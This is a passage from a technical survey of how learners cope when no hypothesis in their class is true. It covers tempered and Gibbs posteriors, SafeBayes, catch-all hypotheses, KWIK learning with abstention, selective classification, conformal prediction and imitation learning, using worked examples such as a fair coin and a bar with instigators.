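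The posterior can't be read as the probability that a hypothesis is the best one available either, though Grünwald and Langford describe priors over classifiers in this way, while noting that they are not Bayesian priors in the usual sense. In the fair coin example, the two hypotheses are equally good, but the learner is nearly always very sure of one of them. Bayes' law uses the probability of the data under a hypothesis, which is the right factor for testing whether that hypothesis is the source of the data. The claim that a hypothesis is merely the closest in its class is compatible with many different sources, so it does not determine a probability for the data.

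Treating hypotheses as experts avoids the difficulty, because the log-loss bound then justifies the weights as measures of trust. Pier Giovanni Bissiri, Chris Holmes and Stephen Walker gave a related justification in 2016. In Jewson's account, they define the posterior as the distribution q over hypotheses that minimises

E_q[total loss on the data] + D(q, prior)

A learner can choose a distribution q over hypotheses by minimising the sum of two terms. The first is the average loss of a hypothesis drawn from q, which favours hypotheses that fit the data. The second penalises q for moving away from the prior. With log loss, the solution is exactly the posterior from Bayes' law. The definition doesn't require any hypothesis to be true, and the learner can replace log loss with the loss it cares about, such as squared error, in which case the solution is called a Gibbs posterior.

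This gives the weights a clear purpose but does not make them degrees of confidence. For example, doubling the loss does not change which hypothesis has the lowest loss, but it makes the posterior more concentrated. Log loss has a natural scale because probabilities must sum to 1, but for other losses the user has to choose a scale, and that choice determines how certain the learner appears.

### Learning more slowly

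One repair reduces the influence of the data. A tempered posterior raises the probability that each hypothesis gives to the data to a power η, called the learning rate:

tempered posterior of h ∝ P(h) · P(e | h)^η

At η = 1 this is Bayes' law, and at η = 0 the learner keeps its prior. Values in between make it learn more slowly than Bayes' law does. In the example with the wrong variance, η = 1/4 doubles the width of the interval and restores the 95% coverage. But this value depends on the true variance, which the learner did not know. Jewson adds that when a model has several parameters, a single learning rate cannot in general give all of them the right coverage.

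Grünwald and van Ommen choose η from the data with a method called SafeBayes. For each candidate η and each observation, the learner computes the tempered posterior from the earlier data, then the expected log loss of predicting the observation with one hypothesis drawn from that posterior. SafeBayes picks the η with the lowest total loss across the observations.

SafeBayes works because it scores a single hypothesis drawn at random from the posterior. Such a hypothesis cannot, on average, beat the best one in the class, so a low score means that most of the posterior weight is on good hypotheses. If SafeBayes scored the whole mixture instead, hypercompression would give bad posteriors low scores, and the method would choose an η near 1.

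In the regression experiments, SafeBayes performed far better than standard Bayes when the model was wrong and nearly as well when it was right. With the wrong model, it needed about twice as much data to reach the same squared error, as expected when half the points carry almost no information. In a simpler example with polynomial curves, it chose an η of about 0.4. Setting η by a standard Bayesian method failed badly, as did several common methods of choosing a model, including some forms of cross-validation. Grünwald had earlier proved that SafeBayes converges to the closest hypothesis, but the proof applies to an average of the successive posteriors and requires a limit on how much the hypotheses' probabilities can differ. The regression models do not satisfy that requirement, so the evidence for them is experimental.

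Slower learning helps little with the fair coin. With η = 0.1, the learner still has a probability of about 0.68 of being more than 99% sure of a false hypothesis at flip 10,000, because a fixed η only makes the steps of the random walk smaller. SafeBayes does not favor a lower η either, because a draw of either hypothesis has the same expected loss, so every η has the same expected score. SafeBayes is designed to find the best single hypothesis, but predicting well here requires averaging two.

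### Scoring the mixture

Prediction-centred posteriors are designed to find that average. *Predictively Oriented Posteriors* (2025) describes a posterior that stabilises around the mixture of hypotheses that predicts best, even when this means keeping weight on several of them indefinitely. A simple version with log loss replaces the average loss of the hypotheses with the loss of their average prediction.

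Suppose the fair coin has landed heads 5,050 times in 10,000 flips. The ordinary posterior favors a heads probability of 3/4 over 1/4 by about 3^100 to 1. A learner that instead picks the best-predicting mixture puts weight w on 3/4 and 1 − w on 1/4, so it predicts heads with probability 1/4 + w/2. This matches the observed frequency of 0.505 when w is 0.51. As more flips arrive, w tends to 1/2, and keeping weight on both hypotheses lets the learner predict the fair coin correctly.

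Such a posterior is difficult to compute for some modern models. *Markov chain Monte Carlo for predictively oriented posteriors* (2026) derives an approximation that a computer can evaluate at any given parameter value, as standard simulation methods require. The paper tests it on problems in spatial statistics, physics and epidemiology where the model is false.

How much a mixture helps depends on the class. In the running example, the best mixture of soft cut-offs puts 5/7 of its weight on the cut-off at 70 and the rest on the cut-off at 0. Its divergence from the true source is about 0.22, compared with 0.35 for the cut-off at 70 alone. No mixture can do better, because every soft cut-off makes label 1 at least as likely for small numbers as for large ones, whereas the interval gives most numbers below 20 the label 0. Grünwald and Langford add that the mixture closest to the true source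 in KL divergence can classify worse than the best single classifier. Scoring the mixture is therefore more suitable for a learner that needs good probabilities than for one that needs few wrong labels.

### Checking the model

Changing the update rule does not show the learner that every hypothesis in its class is false. Andrew Gelman and Cosma Shalizi argued in *Philosophy and the Practice of Bayesian Statistics* (2013) that good Bayesian practice includes checking the model with a step outside Bayes' law. The statistician fits a model, works out what kind of data it would produce, compares this with the real data, and revises the model if they differ badly. On this view, the posterior is useful for drawing conclusions from a model but cannot show whether the model is adequate.

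In the fair-coin example, the learner's model fails such a check immediately. A learner that is sure after 10,000 flips that the probability of heads is 3/4 should expect about 7,500 heads in that many flips, with a standard deviation of about 43, but it sees about 5,000. The posterior doesn't reveal this mismatch because it only compares the two hypotheses with each other.

The monopolist would quickly discover that its model is wrong if it checked sales at each price, because it expects about 6.7 sales at $10 and sees about 2. Checking only average revenue would not reveal the error, since average revenue equals the monopolist's forecast.

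Grünwald and van Ommen show that the learner with the fair coin has a concentrated posterior at most moments, as it would if it had found the truth. But every time the random walk returns to zero, the learner is back at even odds. They prove for a simplified class of models that a Bayesian expects such episodes to have a very small total. With the fair coin, the total grows roughly as the square root of the number of flips, so a check that adds up the episodes detects the failure.

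A failed check gives little information about what should replace the model. In the coin example, a person can easily see a better model, but a learner that can represent only two hypotheses cannot adopt it. Gelman and Shalizi rely on the statistician to think of a new model. A bounded learner working alone would need its own way to generate one, and it would have to choose its checks without knowing what its current model is missing.

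### Reserving weight for something else

The learner could instead reserve some prior probability for the possibility that the true hypothesis is missing from its class. The philosopher Abner Shimony proposed in 1970 that scientists keep a "catch-all" hypothesis that none of the specific hypotheses is true. The enlarged class then contains a true hypothesis by definition, so realizability seems easy to restore.

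The catch-all, however, gives the data no definite probability. For example, the hypothesis that the coin's chance of heads is neither 1/4 nor 3/4 does not determine how likely the next flip is to land heads. Without that probability, the learner cannot calculate P(e), the denominator in Bayes' law, so it cannot calculate the posterior of any hypothesis. It can still compare the specific hypotheses, because P(e) cancels from their odds, but these are the same odds that misled it before.

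Making up a likelihood for the catch-all does not help much. If the learner lets the catch-all give every flip a probability of one half, the catch-all gains 0.144 nats per flip on average and soon dominates the posterior. But it is then just the fair-coin hypothesis, and it would predict badly if the coin strictly alternated between heads and tails. If the catch-all instead gave each observed flip a probability of only 1/4, it would never gain on the better of the two specific hypotheses. In either case, the posterior depends on a number the learner made up, because "none of the above" does not imply one.

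Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn proposed in *New Theory about Old Evidence* (2016) that the learner leave this number open by representing the catch-all with a set of probability assignments instead of a single one. When someone thinks of a new hypothesis, it takes some of the catch-all's prior weight, and the odds among the old hypotheses stay the same. The learner then evaluates the new hypothesis on all the evidence so far.

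Suppose the learner started with 45% on each of its two coin hypotheses and 10% on the catch-all. After 10,000 flips with 5,050 heads, someone suggests that the coin is fair, and the learner moves half of the catch-all's original weight to this new hypothesis. The fair coin starts at odds of 1 to 9 against the hypothesis of 3/4, but it makes the recorded flips about e^1383 times more probable than that hypothesis does, so it overtakes both old hypotheses. The learner needs no new flips if it kept its counts of heads and tails.

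The remaining 5% still assigns no definite probability to the data. The learner can therefore say that a fair coin is far more probable than either old hypothesis, but not how probable it is overall. Wenmackers and Romeijn's method also needs a new hypothesis to work with and provides no way to generate one. Until there is one, the catch-all records that the learner may be wrong but doesn't change its predictions.

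## Learners that answer only when their hypotheses agree

A learner that might be wrong about an input can decline to label it. To do this well, it has to recognise inputs whose labels the data so far do not settle. One test is whether the hypotheses in the version space disagree about the input. If they all agree, and one of them is true, their shared answer is correct. The results below assume realizability, because without it the hypotheses could all agree on a wrong answer.

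### The parable of the tanks

*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues) retells a story in which the US army built a neural network to distinguish Soviet tanks from American ones. The network did so well with so little training data that the researchers grew suspicious. They found that it had learned to tell bright pictures from dark ones, because all the pictures of Soviet tanks were taken on a sunny day and all the pictures of American tanks on a cloudy day.

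This probably never happened. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects versions of the story that contradict one another about the weather, the tanks and how the mistake was discovered. The story probably began with a speculative question that Edward Fredkin asked at a conference in the 1960s. Taylor and colleagues call it a parable and cite a 1992 article by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, who also called it a "legend". In the Dreyfus version, the network is used to detect tanks hidden in a wood, and there are no Soviet tanks. Taylor and colleagues also report a similar account from the computer scientist Tom Dietterich, whose laboratory had prepared microscope slides of different types of bug on different days. A classifier identified the bugs very accurately from the size of the bubbles in the slides.

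In the parable, two rules fit the training pictures, one about tanks and one about brightness. More pictures from the same two days would also fit both rules, so neither a larger sample nor a test on held-out pictures would help. The researchers needed a classifier that could detect that its training pictures included no Soviet tank on a cloudy day, and request a label for the first such picture it received.

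A low average error rate is not enough here, because it applies only to inputs like those in training. A classifier that mislabels 1% of pictures like its training pictures could still mislabel every American tank on a sunny day. The inputs may also change in response to the classifier, for example if the Soviets start to disguise their tanks.

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible labels for each input, and the set contains the true label at a chosen average rate, such as 95%. It requires the examples to be exchangeable, which means roughly that their order carries no information. When two labels are both plausible, the set usually has to include both, so the method detects ambiguity. But at 95%, the set still leaves out the true label about 50,000 times in a million. That may be too many for the uses that concern Taylor and colleagues, where a single error could be highly undesirable.

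### The KWIK protocol

Li and colleagues introduced "knows what it knows" (KWIK) learning, which requires every answer to be accurate. The learner may instead output ⊥, meaning "I don't know", a limited number of times. A run goes as follows:

1. The learner and its environment both know the hypothesis class H and two small numbers, ε and δ.
2. The environment chooses a target h* from H. It may choose as an adversary would.
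3. In each round, the environment chooses an input x, again as an adversary might, and shows it to the learner.
4. The learner outputs either an answer or ⊥.
5. If the learner answers, the answer must be within ε of the correct output, h*(x). A single worse answer makes the whole run a failure, and the probability of a failed run must be at most δ.
6. If the learner outputs ⊥, it sees the label, possibly with noise. If it answers, it sees nothing.
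7. The total number of ⊥s must stay within a limit B(ε, δ), which should ideally grow only polynomially in 1/ε, 1/δ and the size of the problem.

Here ε limits how far off each answer can be, whereas in PAC learning it limits how often the learner is wrong. For yes/no labels, every answer must be right. The learner also isn't told when it has given a bad answer, because it sees labels only after outputting ⊥.

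The second step depends on the target being in H, which is the realizability assumption. If the target came from outside H, Li and colleagues would still require the limit on ⊥s to hold, but the answers could be wrong. They left the unrealizable case open, and *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning* (2011) later addressed it.

Taylor and colleagues apply the protocol to the tanks. Suppose the class contains the hypothesis that the user cares about the type of tank and the hypothesis that the user cares about brightness. Both fit the training pictures, but they disagree about an American tank in bright light. The learner outputs ⊥, a person labels the picture, and the learner drops the brightness hypothesis. This works only if the class includes both hypotheses.

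### Enumeration

For a finite class and exact labels, Li and colleagues give a simple method, the enumeration algorithm. Like the halving algorithm, it tracks the version space V. If the hypotheses in V all assign an input the same label, it outputs that label. If they disagree, it outputs ⊥, receives the correct label and removes every hypothesis that got it wrong.

The true hypothesis always stays in V, so when the hypotheses in V all agree, they agree with the truth, and every answer is correct. When they disagree, they cannot all match the label, so each ⊥ removes at least one of them. Once only one is left, there can be no more disagreement. The number of ⊥s is therefore at most

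|H| − 1

Only the first half of this argument, about correct answers, needs realizability.

In one example, a bar has n regular patrons. One is an instigator and another is a peacemaker, and a fight breaks out whenever the instigator is there without the peacemaker. The learner sees which patrons are in the bar and must predict whether there will be a fight, without knowing who the instigator and the peacemaker are.

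With 10 patrons, there are 10 possible instigators and 9 possible peacemakers for each, which makes 90 hypotheses. The enumeration algorithm therefore outputs ⊥ at most 89 times. A learner that only memorised the result for each group could output ⊥ 1,024 times, once for every possible group. With 20 patrons, the limits are 379 and 1,048,576.

Suppose patrons 1 to 5 are in the bar on the first night. The hypotheses disagree, so the learner outputs ⊥, and then a fight breaks out. The instigator must be one of these five and the peacemaker one of the other five, which leaves 25 hypotheses. If only patrons 6 to 10 come the next night, all 25 predict peace, so the learner can predict it with certainty although it has never seen that group before.

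The actual number of ⊥s in the bar is always below 89, because the first ⊥ rules out at least nine hypotheses. For other classes, an adversary can reach the limit. Suppose the target is the highest cut-off in the earlier class of 2^20 evenly spaced cut-offs. The adversary asks about a number just above the lowest cut-off, then one just above the next, and so on. Each label removes a single cut-off, so the learner outputs ⊥ 1,048,575 times. If the numbers were instead drawn uniformly at random from the range, a new one would be ambiguous only if it fell closer to the true cut-off than any earlier number on its side. After n numbers, the chance of this is at most 2/(n + 1), so the learner would output fewer than 30 ⊥s on average over the first million numbers.

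### Noisy observations

With noisy labels, the learner can no longer reject a hypothesis after one conflicting observation. In the simplest case, the biased coin mentioned earlier, the learner must state the probability of heads to within ε. It outputs ⊥ for the first T flips and from then on answers with the fraction that landed heads. By Hoeffding's inequality, this fraction is off by more than ε with probability at most 2e^(−2Tε²), which is no more than δ when

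T ≥ (1/(2ε²)) · ln(2/δ)

For δ = 0.05, that is 185 flips when ε = 0.1 and about 18,400 when ε = 0.01. If the learner could observe the probability directly, it would need only one ⊥.

For larger classes, the learner can treat an input as ambiguous when hypotheses that have done well so far differ by more than ε on it. In her talk for MIRI, Taylor describes this as a game that the learner can win with high probability if the class is a small finite set or a low-dimensional linear class.

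Li and colleagues illustrate learning a linear class without noise with a navigation problem. An agent repeatedly travels from one place to another by one of three routes. Each stretch of a route has three known features, and its cost is a weighted sum of them. The true weights are 1, 2 and 0, but the agent does not know them. On its first trip it takes the middle route, which has four stretches with features (1, 1, 1) that cost 3 each and one with features (1, 0, 0) that costs 1, for a total of 13.

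Weights of 1, 1 and 1 fit these costs perfectly. An agent that adopts them predicts a cost of 14 for each of the other routes, so it takes the middle route forever and never discovers that the top route costs only 12.

A KWIK learner instead works out which costs its data determine. A stretch with features (0, 1, 1) must cost 3 − 1 = 2, whatever the weights are, because (0, 1, 1) is (1, 1, 1) minus (1, 0, 0). A stretch with features (0, 0, 1) is not a combination of the two kinds already seen, so the learner outputs ⊥. The agent provisionally assumes that this stretch is free, which makes the top route worth trying. After that trip it can calculate all three weights.

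With d features, the learner outputs ⊥ at most d times, because each ⊥ adds a stretch that is not a combination of earlier ones. When the costs are noisy, the learner must also see enough similar inputs for the noise to average out, and the limit on ⊥s then grows as d³/ε⁴, ignoring logarithms.

The protocol allows adversarial inputs because, as in the navigation problem, the agent's own choices determine which stretches it sees, so it cannot assume that future inputs will resemble past ones. Earlier algorithms for efficient exploration separated what the agent had learned accurately from what it had not, and Li and colleagues designed KWIK to formalize that separation.

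### Asking can cost far more than guessing

Any KWIK learner can become an ordinary online learner by guessing whenever it would have output ⊥. For yes/no labels, it then makes at most one mistake for each ⊥ it replaces. The reverse does not hold, and *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (2015) describes KWIK as a strict restriction of the mistake-bound model.

Li and colleagues give the example of conjunctions, which are rules that output "true" only if certain variables are all 1. The learner does not know which variables those are. A learner that is allowed to make mistakes can start by requiring every variable to be 1 and answer "false" to any input where one of them is 0. If the right answer is "true", the variables that were 0 cannot matter, so the learner stops requiring them to be 1. With n variables, it makes at most n + 1 mistakes.

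A KWIK learner may have to output ⊥ on the order of 2^(n/2) times for n variables. For example, if 20 variables are split into 10 pairs and the target requires one particular variable from each pair to be 1, there are 2^10, or 1,024, possible rules. An input with exactly one 1 in each pair satisfies only one of them. If an adversary presents these inputs, each "false" label rules out only one rule, so the learner may output ⊥ 1,023 times. The learner that guesses "false" on the same inputs makes at most one mistake.

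*Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) relates KWIK to a problem in which the penalty is infinite for a wrong answer and finite for declining to answer. It is then worth declining to answer a thousand times to avoid one mistake. If the penalty for a mistake were also finite, it would make more sense to accept a few mistakes.

### Trading mistakes for questions

Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, allow the learner up to k mistakes and ask how few ⊥s it then needs. Their learner sees the label after every round, because a learner that guesses has to find out when it was wrong. When k is 0, seeing the label after an answer makes no difference, because a unanimous answer is certain to be right.

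When one mistake is allowed, the learner counts how many hypotheses in the version space predict each label. If fewer than √|H| are in the minority, it predicts the majority's label. Otherwise it outputs ⊥. Before the first mistake, each ⊥ removes at least √|H| hypotheses, so the learner outputs ⊥ at most √|H| times. A mistake leaves only the minority, which has fewer than √|H| hypotheses, so the enumeration algorithm can finish with fewer than √|H| further ⊥s. The total is at most 2√|H|, and adjusting the threshold along the way lowers it to about √(2|H|).

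The same idea with k mistakes gives a limit of

(k + 1) · |H|^(1/(k+1))

For 2^20 hypotheses, the numbers fall quickly:

| Mistakes allowed | Most ⊥s needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,048,575 |
| 1 | 2,048 |
| 3 | 128 |
| 9 | 40 |
| 20 | 0 |

The last row is the halving algorithm, which never declines to answer.

Sayedi and colleagues relate the problem to the puzzle of finding the highest floor from which an egg can fall without breaking. With one egg, you have to try every floor in turn, just as the enumeration algorithm may have to remove one hypothesis at a time. With two eggs, you can skip floors until the first one breaks, then use the second to search the gap. For 100 floors, 14 drops are enough. Allowing k mistakes corresponds to having k + 1 eggs.

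Their general method requires counting the hypotheses on each side, which a bounded learner often cannot do. They therefore give faster methods for particular classes, including monotone disjunctions, which are rules that output "true" if at least one of a set of relevant variables is 1. The learner sorts the variables into relevant, irrelevant and undecided. It answers "true" if a relevant variable is 1 and "false" if every variable that is 1 is irrelevant. Otherwise, it guesses "true" if at least two undecided variables are 1 and outputs ⊥ if only one is.

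A wrong guess shows that all those undecided variables are irrelevant, which settles at least two of them. Each ⊥ settles one, so a learner that makes M mistakes on n variables outputs ⊥ at most n − 2M times. With 20 variables, it makes at most 10 mistakes, and at most 20 mistakes and ⊥s combined. Without ⊥, the best guarantee is 20 mistakes, so this method has a better worst case whenever a ⊥ does less harm than a mistake.

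These limits depend on the size of the class, and some classes are much easier to learn than their size suggests. Li and colleagues asked whether some "dimension" could measure how hard a class is for KWIK learning. Zhang and Chaudhuri (2016) define one for yes/no labels in *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions*. They extend the mistake trees behind the Littlestone dimension by marking, at each input, the branch the adversary takes if the learner outputs ⊥. For a given number of allowed mistakes, the resulting dimension is the smallest total of mistakes and ⊥s that any deterministic learner can guarantee.

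The algorithm answers whenever all hypotheses in the version space agree. Otherwise, it calculates the largest total that the adversary could still force after each possible label and after ⊥, and picks the choice with the smallest such total. The method also works for infinite classes when the dimension is finite, but calculating the dimension may be very hard.

### Unanimous prediction

*Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision with Application to Learning Semantic Mappings* (Khani, Rinard and Liang, 2016) studies a learner that has a fixed set of labelled examples and cannot request more labels. The system answers an input only if every hypothesis consistent with the training data gives the same output, and otherwise outputs "don't know". If the true hypothesis is in the class and the training labels are correct, the system is never wrong, even if an adversary chose the training inputs.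 No other system with this guarantee can answer more inputs, because any further answer would contradict a hypothesis that might be true.

They apply the idea to translating questions about geography into a formal language for databases. Each hypothesis maps every word to a collection of formal symbols, and the translation of a phrase combines the symbols for its words. Suppose the training data contain "cities in Iowa", "cities in Ohio" and "area of Iowa". The system can then translate "area of Ohio" without knowing which word produced which symbol. It takes the symbols for "cities in Ohio", removes those for "cities in Iowa" and adds those for "area of Iowa".

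Infinitely many mappings may fit the data, so the system cannot check them all. Khani and colleagues show that comparing two is enough if the system chooses the second at random from a small region around the first. If the consistent mappings disagree about a phrase, the ones that agree with the first mapping form a thin slice of the whole set, like a line across a square, and a random choice has zero probability of landing on it. So if the two mappings agree, all the others do too, with probability 1. A bounded learner can therefore test for unanimity without checking every hypothesis.

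This shortcut requires the system to allow mappings that assign a word fractional numbers of symbols. These extra mappings can add disagreements but cannot remove existing ones, so the system's answers stay correct and it outputs "don't know" more often. Noise has a similar effect. If an adversary may have changed up to a certain number of training outputs, the system can keep every mapping that fits the data to within that many changes. More mappings must then agree before the system answers, so it answers less often.

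Khani and colleagues tested the method on GeoQuery, a standard set of 880 questions, with 600 for training and 280 for testing. Every answer the system gave was correct. It found the right symbols for 70% of the test questions and the complete translation for 59%. The best earlier system had 91.1% precision and recall, so it answered more questions but got some wrong. The guarantee's assumptions do not strictly hold for these questions, so the proof does not guarantee the perfect precision observed here.

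A learner that enlarges its class to make realizability more likely also has to decline more often. After the labels for 40, 90, 65 and 80 in the running example, a learner that considers only cut-offs must decline between 65 and 80, which is 15% of the range. A learner that considers all intervals must also decline below 40, because the interval could start anywhere up to 40, and this raises the total to 55%.

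## What such learners can promise when the truth is outside the class

### A unanimous mistake

Suppose the bar with ten patrons has two instigators, a and b, and one peacemaker. A fight breaks out whenever either instigator is there without the peacemaker. The learner still considers only the 90 hypotheses with a single instigator. On the first night, a comes alone. The hypotheses disagree, so the learner outputs ⊥ and then sees the label "fight". Nine hypotheses remain, which all name a as the instigator and differ only about the peacemaker.

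On the second night, b comes alone. All nine hypotheses predict peace because a is absent, so the learner predicts peace, and a fight breaks out. The learner does not see this label, because the KWIK protocol reveals a label only after the learner outputs ⊥. Later nights do not correct the mistake. The nine hypotheses agree about every group without a, so the learner outputs ⊥ only for groups that include a, and in those groups b, the second instigator, makes no difference. The labels it sees identify the right peacemaker, and after that it never outputs ⊥. It remains wrong about 128 of the 1,024 possible groups, those that include b but neither a nor the peacemaker.

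Agreement therefore shows only that the data determine the answer if the truth is in the class. If the learner saw the label every night, as in the version by Sayedi and colleagues, the fight on the second night would eliminate all nine hypotheses. This would show that the truth was outside the class, but it would leave the learner with no hypothesis to predict with.

A larger class helps with this bar. If the learner adds the 360 hypotheses with two instigators and a peacemaker, 81 hypotheses survive the first night. In eight of these, b is the second instigator, so the learner asks about b. But a third instigator would cause the same failure.

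Another response is to require less of the best hypothesis. Arbital's *Reliable prediction* describes a KWIK learner with 100 experts, one of which must be "efficient" relative to the others, presumably meaning that the others could not be used to improve its predictions. This is weaker than requiring a true hypothesis, since an efficient expert can still miss patterns that every other expert misses too. The bar example fails even this weaker requirement. Experts that name a are right about a's visits and wrong about b's, and the reverse holds for experts that name b, so each kind could be used to improve the other's predictions.

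### Room for an approximation error

Szita and Szepesvári relaxed the KWIK requirement in *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning* to allow for classes whose best hypothesis is off by as much as D. With such a class, the learner cannot guarantee answers within ε of the truth, so the permitted error has to grow with D.

A learner can still bound its error when the truth is outside a finite class H, provided that labels are exact numbers and the best hypothesis in H is always within D of the truth. The learner discards a hypothesis when a label differs from its prediction by more than D, so the best hypothesis always survives. If the surviving predictions for an input span at most 2D, the learner answers with their midpoint. This is within D of the best hypothesis's prediction, and so within 2D of the truth. If the predictions span more than 2D, the learner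 outputs ⊥ and sees the label. The label cannot be within D of both the highest and the lowest prediction, so at least one hypothesis is discarded. The learner therefore outputs ⊥ at most |H| − 1 times, as in the realizable case.

This learner has to know D in advance, and D has to bound the error on every input. With yes/no labels, coded as 1 and 0, a hypothesis that is wrong about even one input has D = 1, and a tolerance of 1 allows either answer. The relaxation therefore doesn't help in the bar example. It is better suited to numerical predictions, such as costs or probabilities, that are slightly wrong everywhere.

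Szita and Szepesvári wanted such predictions for model-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns a model of what its actions do and plans with it. When a KWIK learner supplies the model, its ⊥s mark what the agent still has to explore, and if the learner is efficient, so is the agent. They prove that this remains true under the agnostic definition, but find that learning can be much slower, even in simple problems. According to Taylor and colleagues, the number of labels may be exponential in the number of dimensions even when the hypotheses are linear.

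A high-dimensional space contains exponentially many directions that are nearly at right angles to one another, and an adversary can exploit this. For each of these directions, take a linear hypothesis that predicts 10 along it and something between −1 and 1 along all the others. Let D be 1, and let the answers be off by at most 4. The adversary asks about one direction after another, and every label is 0. Each time, the next label could be 0 or 10, and no answer is within 4 of both, so the learner must output ⊥. Each label rules out only one of these hypotheses. If the truth were exactly linear, as in the navigation problem, d labels of 0 in independent directions would show that all d weights were zero.

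Taylor and colleagues want a learner to flag its predictions when the world contains patterns that none of its hypotheses can model well. Agnostic KWIK learning achieves less than this, since it only tolerates a known amount of error.

### Giving the same answer as the best hypothesis

In selective classification, the learner uses a batch of labelled examples to produce a classifier and a rule for when to decline. Ran El-Yaniv and Yair Wiener analysed the realizable case in 2010. The learner answers only where the whole version space agrees, as in unanimous prediction, and the theory gives conditions under which it can answer most inputs.

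In 2011 they dropped realizability and changed the goal to giving the same label as the best hypothesis in the class wherever the learner answers, whether or not that label is correct. Since the best hypothesis may make mistakes on the sample, the learner cannot keep only the hypotheses that fit the sample perfectly. Instead, it finds the hypothesis with the fewest mistakes, keeps it along with every other hypothesis whose error on the sample is within some margin of its error, and answers only where all of them agree. With independent examples and a suitable margin, the best hypothesis is very probably among those it keeps. The learner can check an input without listing them all. It looks for the best-fitting hypothesis that labels the input differently from the one with the fewest mistakes, and declines to answer if that hypothesis fits almost as well.

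In the bar with two instigators, suppose each patron turns up independently on half of all nights and the learner has records of many nights. The two best hypotheses have the right peacemaker and either a or b as the instigator, and each is wrong on one night in eight. The learner keeps both and declines to predict when they disagree. They disagree when exactly one of the two instigators is there without the peacemaker, which happens on a quarter of nights. The learner is right on all other nights.

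The learner succeeded because the two hypotheses were tied. If b came to the bar only one night in ten, the hypothesis that names a would be wrong on 2.5% of nights and the one that names b on 22.5%. With enough data, the learner would drop the hypothesis that names b and follow the one that names a. It would then repeat the original mistake of predicting peace on nights when b came and both a and the peacemaker stayed away. Its guarantee would still hold, because the best hypothesis makes the same mistake.

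Declining to answer some inputs can even raise the error rate on the rest. Suppose the cut-off learner is trying to learn the interval from 20 up to 70 and keeps all cut-offs between 65 and 75. It declines in that range and otherwise agrees with the cut-off at 70, which is wrong below 20. It answers 90% of inputs and gets 22% of those wrong, while the cut-off at 70 is wrong on 20% of all inputs. The rate rises because the learner declines where its hypotheses disagree, and the best of them is correct throughout that range.

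### Coverage without a true hypothesis

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and Glenn Shafer set out in a 2005 book, guarantees that the sets of labels it predicts contain the true label at a chosen rate, called the coverage, but guarantees nothing about hypotheses. In a common version, the learner sets aside some labelled examples and scores each by how badly its label fits the learner's current hypothesis. For a new input, the learner scores every possible label in the same way. For 95% coverage, it predicts the set of labels that remain after dropping those that score higher than about 95% of the examples set aside.

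If the examples are exchangeable, every example is equally likely to have any given rank by score, including the new one. The true label therefore scores too high at most about 5% of the time. This argument does not use the hypothesis class, so the coverage holds even if every hypothesis is false.

But the coverage is an average over inputs. Suppose the learner uses the cut-off at 70, while the true labels come from the interval. A label that agrees with the cut-off scores 0, and any other label scores the distance between the number and 70. The true labels for numbers below 20 disagree with the cut-off and score between 50 and 70, and all other true labels score 0. Only 5% of true labels score above 65, so with many examples the learner drops labels that score higher than that. It then gives both labels for every number from 5 to 100, and only the label 1 for numbers below 5, where the true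 label is 0. The set contains the true label 95% of the time, as promised, but it is wrong whenever it contains a single label.

A better score gives a more useful result with the same hypothesis. If a label that disagrees with the cut-off gets the number itself as its score, the learner drops labels that score above 15. It then gives both labels for numbers up to 15 and one label for larger numbers, and it is wrong only between 15 and 20. Exchangeability provides the coverage with either score, but to choose the better one, the learner needs some idea of where its hypothesis fails.

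Exchangeability, which Taylor and colleagues call only slightly weaker than the i.i.d. assumption, fails when new inputs stop resembling the old ones. If every new number were below 5, the learner with the first score would be wrong every time.

### A prior that is wrong by a bounded factor

In her talk for MIRI, Jessica Taylor weakened the assumption in Bayesian terms. The learner has a prior Q over functions f that assign a label to every input. Q is wrong, and the world is instead a draw from an unknown "true" prior P. The learner should do almost as well, in expectation over P, as if it had known P. Nothing of this kind is possible if Q and P can differ in any way at all, so Taylor adds a condition:

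Q(f) ≥ P(f)/k for every f

Q may give a function less weight than P does, but only by a factor of up to k. When P puts all its weight on a single function, this is the ordinary grain of truth condition, with a prior weight of at least 1/k on that function. In general, Q is a mixture that puts weight 1/k on P and the rest on some other distribution. By the log-loss bound for mixtures, a learner that predicts with Q loses at most ln k nats more in total than one that predicts with P.

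For safety, the more useful consequence concerns rare events. Let A be the set of functions that would lead a given learner to a disaster, and let p be its probability under Q. Summing the condition over A gives

P(A) = Σ P(f) ≤ Σ k · Q(f) = kp

A learner can calculate probabilities under Q, at least in principle, but not under P. If it behaves so that a disaster has probability one in a million under Q, and k is 1,000, then the probability under P is at most one in a thousand. The learner can thus protect itself against a prior that it knows to be wrong, provided it can make the disaster's probability under Q so small that it is still acceptable when multiplied by k.

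The condition still requires Q to give some weight to everything that has weight under P. In the bar, a prior over single instigators gives zero weight to there being two, so no k is large enough. Suppose the learner spreads 1% of its prior evenly over the 360 hypotheses with two instigators. If P is also spread evenly over those 360, k is 100. If P puts all its weight on one of them, k is 36,000, and the bound is informative only when p is below one in 36,000.

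Taylor and colleagues make a similar suggestion for a learner with one joint distribution over the answers to all possible questions. The learner might have useful guarantees if that distribution is a mixture of a good distribution and others. In the talk, Taylor said that initial results for online supervised learning were promising but the work was unfinished.

### Imitating someone who can be asked

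Several guarantees apply the same idea to a learner that acts and can ask a person for help when unsure. Such a learner needs a hypothesis about the person, either in addition to or instead of one about the world. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) study an imitator that tries to act as a demonstrator would, in an environment that never restarts. They assume nothing about the environment, because the imitator does not have to predict it, but they do assume realizability for the demonstrator, whose policy must belong to a known countable class and have positive prior weight.

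The imitator ranks the policies in the class by posterior weight. It considers a policy only if the policy's weight is at least α times the combined weight of that policy and all those ranked above it. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these policies assigns to that action, and with the remaining probability it asks the demonstrator to act. Suppose it considers two policies, which give the first of two actions probabilities of 0.7 and 0.5. The imitator takes the first action with probability 0.5 and the second with probability 0.3, and it asks the demonstrator to act with probability 0.2.

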